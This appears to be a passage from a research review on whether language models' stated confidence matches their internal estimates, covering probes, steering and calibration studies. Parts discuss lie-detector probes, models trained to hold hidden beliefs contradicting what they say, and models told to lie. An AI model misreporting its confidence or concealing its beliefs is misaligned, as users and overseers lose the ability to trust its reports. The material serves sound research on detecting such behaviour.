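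Sarfati and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained with the method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which aims to improve calibration, on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems. Recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. But the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

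*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the same split in small Qwen2.5 models tested on 842 questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.037 against 0.050). The probe had the lower Brier score (0.152 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%, like a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day.

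A difference in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal representations contain more information than its stated probabilities. The higher AUROC of GLM-4.5-Air's probe is better evidence, because no order-preserving correction could make the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe does. This AUROC gap could reflect either a readout failure or a probe advantage.

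Recalibration also depends on new questions resembling the old ones. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the forecasting model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.587, so recalibration could not have made them very informative. The probe was also less well calibrated on these questions, but its ECE of 0.140 was still lower than the stated probabilities' 0.178.

### Removing evidence and skipping the reasoning

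Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecasting model's written reasoning shows what influences its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the average stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of the 460, or 23%, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated attempts at the same prompt.

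A separate test added a misleading article, written by another model, to the prompts for 489 questions. The forecasting model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions. It was influenced by the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

Across both tests, changes in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and went in the same direction 84% of the time. Even in the 107 cases where the reasoning hardly changed, the direction matched 79% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning. The reasoning did leave something out, but the stated probability mostly moved with the internal estimate, which points toward agreement between reports and beliefs.

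Some of the 107 cases may be due to chance, because the researchers averaged only three forecasts for each prompt. The probe's output moved by 6.5 points in these cases, compared with 8.8 in others where the stated probability changed just as much. Sarfati and colleagues think the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but random variation in the stated numbers could also produce this pattern.

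A third test used the 32-billion-parameter version of the model and made it answer immediately by supplying an empty reasoning section. Its stated confidence hardly changed. Across questions, the rank correlation between its confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90. On 67% of questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

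The model therefore rarely seems to revise its confidence while reasoning. Probes of the smaller version also had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The reasoning is probably not what makes the stated probabilities too high.

### Continuing from a wrong step

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* appears to show a much larger failure to report. Goel and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and made 900 more versions in which one earlier answer was wrong. They used five kinds of error, including adding 1 to the right answer, multiplying it by 10 and using the wrong unit. They then tested four small Qwen and Llama models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

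The probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, and they generalised to new kinds of error. Probes trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth always had an AUROC above 0.91. But without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged in any of 258 responses. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave a very high or very low one, and their answers were wrong about as often in both cases.

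But the probe estimated whether an earlier step contained an error, while the confidence score was about the final answer. Among problems with a planted error, the probe's AUROC for predicting whether that error would spoil the final answer was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. A model could therefore have an internal sign of the error and still have no good estimate of whether its answer was right.

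The test of failure was also weak because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, so there were few correct answers that a planted error could change. Planted errors lowered the share of problems solved by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Goel and colleagues do not claim that the models used the information the probes detected. In one experiment, they had the models redo the step before the one the probe flagged. The probe then flagged between 32% and 39% of cases, down from at least 96%, but accuracy did not improve. The pattern the probe detected may have had little to do with why the answers were wrong.

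### Does a probe measure correctness or belief?

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct estimates their chance of being correct, which can differ from the model's confidence in them. Suppose a model believes each of 100 answers with 93% confidence, and 70 are right. It reports 93% every time, so its reports match its beliefs. A probe trained on the same kind of answer will still give about 70%, because that minimises its training loss. The 23-point difference measures the model's overconfidence, not a gap between its reports and its beliefs.

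A probe can turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that the model itself does not hold. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who relies on an uncle for stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, even though he believes the opposite.

This weakens Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Their results show that someone with access to the activations and a large set of forecasts with known outcomes can produce calibrated probabilities. The model itself may never combine the same information into an estimate. The results could come from a model that accurately reports an overconfident internal estimate, or from one whose internal estimate is 70% but which states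 93%.

A probe may also learn a feature that only correlates with truth. Researchers need settled facts to label training data reliably, and most settled facts are also widely believed. A probe that detected whether a claim is widely believed would do as well on this data as one that detected truth, but it would fail where popular opinion is wrong.

Early probes' errors on negated sentences may be a failure of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained without negations were only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that responded to the familiar association between "earth" and "orbits the sun" but not to "doesn't" would make this mistake. Even with negated sentences about companies in the training data, accuracy was only 53% to 60%.

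Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it can still find a probe that tracks popular opinion instead of truth. The method requires the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The probabilities that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe that tracks these can meet the requirement.

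None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot represent what is true. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in many areas because doing so was useful. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. They think whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, which current probes do not answer.

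### What would make a representation a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** It should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know, such as basic geography. Disputed questions about economics or free will are no use as tests.
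- **Coherence:** It should give the same answer when a sentence is rephrased, assign probabilities that fit together, and work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** Researchers should be able to read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- **Use:** The model should rely on it when deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein think neither accuracy nor coherence is enough without the other conditions. Neither can distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed, as contrast-consistent search shows for coherence.

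Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. Researchers could test whether it uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" by pushing that representation toward false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation probably affects its advice. The result is harder to interpret if the model might be reporting its beliefs dishonestly, because honest and deceptive models would both use their beliefs, but the same change could have opposite effects on what they write.

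Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe meets only some of these conditions. It was fairly accurate, and it kept some of its advantage in calibration on sports and Al Jazeera questions. The researchers did not test whether its probabilities for related claims were coherent, or whether changing the activations would change the stated probability. The rank correlation of 0.57 after changes to the evidence is consistent with the model using the information the probe detects, but the evidence could also have affected the probe's output and the stated probability separately.

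### Probes that fail on new tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested something close to uniformity by training probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, and testing them on the others. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on the other datasets, which suggests transfer, but the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.4 became 0.6. The probes also rarely did better than a simple score based on the token probabilities of the answer, which needs no access to the activations.

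Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of representing whether an answer is right. If so, researchers cannot use a probe trained on trivia to learn what a model believes about a medical diagnosis, even if the probe works well on trivia.

Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to separate true answers from false ones, particularly when both came from the same character. It is not obvious whether a successful probe should track the character's beliefs or the facts, though only tracking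 the facts would be useful for detecting falsehoods.

Some researchers have tried to test probes on models whose real beliefs they know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. These beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and affected their behaviour on other tasks. The paper tested two probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and another model that read the written reasoning.

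When 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters were told or encouraged to lie, all four methods worked better on the more capable ones. But both probes and the token-probability classifier did much worse on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. Only the model that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. This was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

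Researchers have some replies to these failures. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. A model could store its judgments about simple sentences in one layer and about complex ones in another, and a better method might read both. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three mistaken assumptions in existing methods and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. Researchers who want to study one task can train a probe on that task, as Sarfati and colleagues did.

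Even a narrow probe can find information that a model's answers do not show. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. Part of this gain was easy to achieve because, in one group, the same wrong answer made up at least half of the sample, so choosing the most common answer would always have failed. But success still required finding a right answer that the model rarely gave. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the model may favour likely wording over accuracy, which would be a readout failure and would not require an incentive to mislead.

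A probe can also succeed because of how the questions are worded. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would give consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Because these probes aren't trained on correctness, they come a little closer to measuring the model's own uncertainty. They compared each probe with a simple classifier that used only the question's words. At the earliest layer where the probes became informative, the probes failed to beat this classifier in 12 of 24 comparisons, including 9 of the 11 that involved factual recall. Probes of later layers generally did better. Without such a comparison, a probe that has learned which topics are difficult can be mistaken for one that detects the model's uncertainty.

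### How the wording of the question changes the answer

The stated probability can be as unreliable as the probe. Ghosh and colleagues used three formats to ask five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, how confident they were. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing scored zero.

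If all three formats measured the same confidence, a model that gave one answer a higher number than another should usually have given it a stronger label too. Before running the study, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. The actual correlations were far lower:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and decision to answer | −0.07 |
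| Label and decision to answer | 0.25 |

The models' stated confidence was also hard to reconcile with their decisions to answer or pass. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is at least 90% confident should always answer. The models stated at least 90% confidence 13,121 times out of 15,000, but passed in 27% of those cases.

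The poor agreement may be partly due to so many of the numbers being near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Even so, these models would have seemed extremely confident to someone who asked only for a number, but often cautious to someone who let them decline to answer. The size of a gap between report and belief, and perhaps its direction, would depend on which question the researcher asked.

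Smolin and Wilder's strongest models gave consistent answers to differently worded questions, which suggests that more capable models are less sensitive to wording. For smaller models like those in the probing studies, a gap between stated probabilities and internal representations is more convincing if it appears under several wordings.

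## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

When a user asks a language model how confident it is in an answer, the model could assess the answer then or use an assessment it made earlier. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for an earlier assessment. A confidence signal formed as the model processed its answer, remained in the activations just after the answer, and influenced the rating the model gave when asked.

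Overconfidence could therefore enter at two points. If the signal is too high, the model may be sincerely reporting an inflated belief. If the number rises only when the model turns the signal into words, the report overstates the belief.

### A signal stored just after the answer

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, a fine-tuned model with 62 layers. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The activations at the line break cannot reflect the request, which comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model had assessed the answer before it processed the request.

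One way to test this is steering, or pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues separately averaged the activations for 25 high-confidence answers and 25 low-confidence ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, but there the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

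Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with meaningless averages, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring them at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

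They also copied activations between questions. When they took the line-break activations from an answer the model gave no chance of being right and put them into the prompt for an answer it was almost certain of, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two answers with similar confidence did not have this effect, so the line break seems to carry information about confidence as well as about the answer's content.

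To trace the signal's route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. In a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the last token's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The last token was apparently using the signal stored at the line break, without taking information directly from the answer.

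Information from the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. In the longer prompt, hiding the answer's last token from everything after it changed 50% of ratings. When only the line break could read that token, 20% of ratings still changed.

Most of these results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had no effect, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information. All three models had been fine-tuned, so the experiments cannot show whether preference training changed the stored signal.

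### What the signal adds to token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's stated confidence comes from evaluating how well its answer fits the question, not simply from how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the line-break activations explained another 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the stated confidence.

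But a signal can explain more of a model's stated confidence without being a better guide to whether the answer is right. The average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for its stated confidence. The extra 38% could include habits, such as rating answers on some topics highly, as well as evidence about the answer.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

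Miao and Ungar found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are almost perpendicular in the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe for each. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance (R²) in how often the model was right, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variance in the model's stated confidence.

They then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its original R². The model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend mostly on something other than what the accuracy probe detects.

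Perpendicular directions can carry related information. Suppose one activation measures how familiar a question's topic is, another measures how short the question is, and familiar questions tend to be short. A probe that reads only the first activation is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, but their outputs tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar checked for this and found a weak correlation between combinations of the two sets of directions, usually between 0.23 and 0.36 and at most 0.40.

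The similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. For this test, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between average activations, such as those on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem, so the direction associated with high confidence pointed away from the one associated with high accuracy.

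Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates confidence. Their experiment does not support that explanation well. The combined prompt told the model to give its rating first and then solve the problem. They also report using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore could not have changed those activations, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

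### Correcting the stated number

Miao and Ungar used steering to move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. But to find the steering direction, they had added notes to the prompt, one of which told the model to assign confidence below 20 to most problems. The direction may partly represent following an instruction to sound cautious, which could differ from how the model normally rates its confidence.

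Their correction uses a probe to estimate the chance that the model will solve a problem, then uses steering to push the stated confidence toward that estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 15% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35% to 3% for Mistral-7B and from 36% to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The correction works well, but that may be because the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong. Showing users the probe's estimate directly would give them much the same number.

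Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tried to lower a model's stated confidence only on wrong answers. They asked Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems and then write "yes" or "no" for whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. They then used a probe on the activations between the answer and the rating to detect likely errors, and when it detected one, they rescaled the output of some later parts of the network. This changed 82% of the "yes" ratings on wrong answers to "no", but only 11% of those on right answers. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 52.5% and 12%.

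Evidence of a wrong answer was therefore available before the model rated the answer, and later layers could use it to produce a different rating. This fits a readout failure. But Li and colleagues trained both the probe and the rescaling on marked answers, so a probe advantage is possible here too.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy raises a similar difficulty. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), stated confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04 before such training, while the trained estimates correlated at 0.73. But the trained estimates came from a linear probe instead of the model's words, and the training could have created the ability as well as revealed it.

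### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each token.

The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one, and asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 99. They kept the cases where this made the model much less confident, and traced which components accounted for the drop. In Qwen, these were mainly MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads near the middle and several MLP blocks from the middle onward. Within each model, the components were largely the same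 across three sets of questions.

Removing fewer than 1% of the connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

To investigate why a model would lose confidence when given the right answer, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The replacements were "politician" (right), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (unrelated). On average, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points with right answers, 7.7 with plausible wrong ones and 8.7 with unrelated ones. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model chose, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

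This fits the finding in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that fine-tuned models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. The difference averaged 18 percentage points across the six models tested.

Weakening the components that Zhao and colleagues identified made stated confidence much better calibrated. On one set of factual questions, steering reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where steering at best reduced ECE from 0.28 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 for Llama.

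Some of this improvement came from lowering every rating. As the researchers steered Llama more strongly on the factual questions, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers had not changed, so the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method that adjusts the stated numbers using a curve fitted to graded answers, gave a lower ECE than either of the researchers' interventions in all four reported comparisons.

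### Before and after fine-tuning

Studies that compare pre-trained models with their fine-tuned versions give better evidence about where the inflation comes from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six such pairs on multiple-choice questions. These are the average calibration errors across the six:

| Measure | Pre-trained only | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
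|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the probability given to each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ECE of the percentage stated for each option | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The pre-trained models' answer probabilities were well calibrated, but their stated percentages were far off. Preference training cannot have caused that difference. The method may explain part of it, because the models rated each option separately and their stated percentages did not have to add up to 100. Fine-tuning then made both measures worse, which suggests it changed the models' internal estimates as well as their reports.

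*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. Fine-tuned models had a higher expected calibration error for stated confidence than pre-trained ones (0.29 against 0.19), but the correlation was no weaker (0.17 against 0.12, not a statistically significant difference). A habit of giving higher numbers would produce this pattern, because it would inflate stated confidence without weakening its correlation with token probabilities.

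Token probabilities also become overconfident after fine-tuning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of pre-trained and fine-tuned models 22,267 factual questions. Of the answers given a probability of at least 95%, about 3% to 4% were wrong for the pre-trained models and 10% to 26% for the fine-tuned versions.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of this rise to changes in the models' weights. When they gave three of the fine-tuned models the same plain prompts as the pre-trained ones, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common. The chat format also had a large effect. The pre-trained Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors, while the fine-tuned version made 108 with the plain prompt and 637 in the chat format.

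It is not yet clear which part of the network changes during fine-tuning to produce this overconfidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined entropy neurons, which help regulate how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens, and found them nearly the same before and after fine-tuning.

### Readout failure or trained-in bias?

The evidence suggests that both a readout failure and a trained-in bias contribute. A readout failure better explains why pre-trained models state poorly calibrated numbers even though their answer probabilities are accurate. The further rise in stated confidence after fine-tuning looks more like a trained-in bias, at least where it exceeds the rise in the internal estimate.

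Miao and Ungar found that steering directions from pre-trained models also work on the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 88%, and steering could lower this to 11%. They suggest that the fine-tuned model still has the right signal but fails to express it in the confidence it states. But a trained-in bias could produce the same result if fine-tuning had pushed the model's activations along an existing direction. Without steering, the pre-trained Llama never averaged more than 52% in their tests. The two versions of Mistral-7B differed much less, so fine-tuning does not always have a large effect.

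A better test would measure the same internal estimate of accuracy before and after preference training to see whether it rose along with the stated confidence. None of these studies made that comparison, though Zhao and colleagues propose tracing their components through the stages of training.

A circuit that inflates confidence does not by itself show that a model intends to mislead anyone. Training could have produced the components in Qwen and Llama without the model calculating what it gains from a high number. To test whether a model adjusts its stated confidence for gain, an experiment would have to vary that gain. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which the prompt tells the model to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly". If only the last step before the rating changed, the model would be altering its report while the stored signal stayed the same.

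## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Economists often infer what people believe from their choices instead of asking them. Suppose someone says there is a 60% chance of rain but refuses a bet that pays $2 if it rains and costs $1 if it doesn't. The bet makes money on average at any probability above one third, so this person is acting as if rain were much less likely than they say. But they might just dislike gambling, so we can infer a belief from a choice only if we know something about what the person wants.

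Economists usually assume that people prefer more money to less, and pay them for accurate reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that similar assumptions are hard to justify for a language model, which researchers cannot credibly pay. Asking a person for a probability can also change what they do next, but researchers can avoid this problem with a model by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

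### Testing reports without knowing preferences

Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that do not require knowing the model's preferences. The first checks whether the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of having a disease, and in separate conversations recommends testing 40 of them. If the 20% includes all of that information, those 40 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 60. If 12 of the 40 have it (30%) but only 8 of the 60 do (13%), the decisions reflect information that the stated probabilities left out.

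The second test checks whether the model's decisions change with the probabilities it reports. As its stated probability of disease rises, the model should become more likely to choose actions that are better for a patient who has the disease.

Yamin and colleagues used diagnosis tasks from four medical settings. The models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Models often reason differently each time, so a decision from a second conversation may simply add a second noisy estimate to the first, even if the model withheld no information. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same written reasoning.

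Neither test can detect a model that inflates every report by a fixed rule. If a model always says 40% when it believes 20%, the patients it puts at 40% are those it believes are at 20%, so the results are the same as for honest reports. The first test is better at detecting coarse reports. A model that said 95% for every belief above 80% might still act differently on beliefs of 82% and 99%, so its decisions could reveal a difference missing from its reports.

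### One hidden number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder went further and estimated the belief itself. Besides screening patients for kidney disease, their models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and descriptions of survey experiments whose results they had to predict. For each case, three questions asked how likely something was, and one asked for a plain decision. The other twelve asked for decisions at four thresholds, each presented in three equivalent ways:

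| Act if the chance is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent cost of a missed case | Apparent threshold if reports double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 false alarms | 9.5% |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 false alarms | 18.2% |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 false alarms | 33.3% |
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 false alarms | 50% |

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, *z*, which determines the chance of each answer. For a yes-or-no decision, the equation is

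log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each question and *b* is positive, so a higher *z* always makes action more likely. They fitted the equations to most of the cases. For the remaining fifth, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Their chance of acting rose only loosely with *z*, while the strongest models behaved almost as if they had a fixed cut-off. For the best models, the equations also worked in settings they had not been fitted to. For example, equations fitted to the other two fields and the other two ways of presenting a decision could predict bets in Werewolf.

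Allowing two hidden numbers for each case hardly improved the predictions. The second number should have helped if a model had reported one estimate and acted on another, largely unrelated one. This is evidence that the strongest models' reports and decisions in these tasks come from the same estimate. A shared estimate also explains why a single stated probability could predict over 90% as well as all the other answers combined.

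The reports could still be a distorted version of that estimate. Because they set the scale of *z*, the distortion might show up only in the decision thresholds. Suppose a model doubles the odds in every report, so that it reports a belief of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) as 33% (2 to 4), but decides using its real belief. It would appear to switch at the thresholds in the table's last column.

GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones. Weaker models' thresholds were further off, and these models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented another way. Inflated reports would have shifted the thresholds equally in all three versions, so the difference between versions must have another cause, such as reluctance to gamble.

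A model could use the correct threshold and still inflate its probabilities, because the prompts told the models to reason in writing before they decided. It could write down an inflated probability, compare it with the threshold, and make a decision that matched its inflated report. To detect this, researchers would need evidence from outside the model's answers, such as a probe's estimate.

### Being right and standing by an answer

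A model's stated confidence might predict what it will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this. A model first answered a question and, in a separate prompt, rated how likely its answer was to be correct. A later prompt repeated the question and answer, and the model chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave its rating.

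Kumaran used four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each measure of confidence, he calculated one AUROC for separating the answers the model stood by from those it withdrew, and another for separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap is the first minus the second:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
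|---|---|---|
| One of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain" | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| A number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.018 |

The models' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether their answers were right, but it predicted their later decisions much better. Token probabilities predicted correctness and later decisions about equally well.

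A model's ratings can predict its decisions better than they predict correctness, even if every rating is honest and accurate. Suppose a model rates half its answers at 90% and half at 60%, and these answers are right 90% and 60% of the time. If it stands by only the answers it rated at 90%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some of the 60% answers are right and some of the 90% answers are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

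To rule out this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted each rating from the token probability, then subtracted the predicted rating from the actual one. If the line predicts 70% and the actual rating is 85%, the remainder is +15 points. If ratings were only a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities, the remainders would be random and predict nothing.

For the labelled ratings, the remainders still predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but they predicted correctness no better than guessing (0.49). Kumaran also removed from the token probabilities whatever the ratings could account for. What was left of the token probabilities still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision to withdraw (0.63). So in these models, the information a rating adds to the token probability is mostly about whether the model will stand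 by its answer.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Its reports may still match its beliefs. Someone who overrates their knowledge of geography will be too confident in their answers and will also stand by them. Their extra confidence is sincere, even though it predicts their behaviour and not whether they are right. Kumaran accepts that a confidence estimate does not have to be accurate to count as one. If we infer beliefs from choices, as economists do, a rating that predicts a model's choices well is evidence that the rating reflects what the model believes, even if it is a poor predictor of whether the model's answers are correct.

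The gap also appeared in models that reason in writing. Kumaran tested four of them on four sets of questions, and the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. But the contrast with token probabilities is harder to interpret for these models, because their written reasoning has often already determined the answer, so the token probabilities are close to 100%. In four of the seven combinations where he could compare the two measures, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

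### Does confidence cause the decision?

Ratings could predict decisions without any shared cause inside the model, for instance if the wording of the question affected both. Researchers can test for such a cause by steering the model's activations.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes the larger effect. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it most strongly toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it most strongly toward high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

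The first of these figures partly follows from the design. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weaker. Pushing along that direction should change how often the model abstains, whether or not it represents confidence. A shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers is also nearly the same thing as the outcome, so it unsurprisingly accounts for most of the effect.

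Kumaran's steering test in Gemma 4 avoids this problem. He found a direction by comparing the model's activations just after 100 highly rated answers with those just after 100 low-rated ones, before the model had been told it could abstain. He found a second direction the same way, using token probabilities instead of ratings. The two overlapped, so he removed from the first direction the part it shared with the second, then added the rest to the model's activations as it decided whether to keep its answer.

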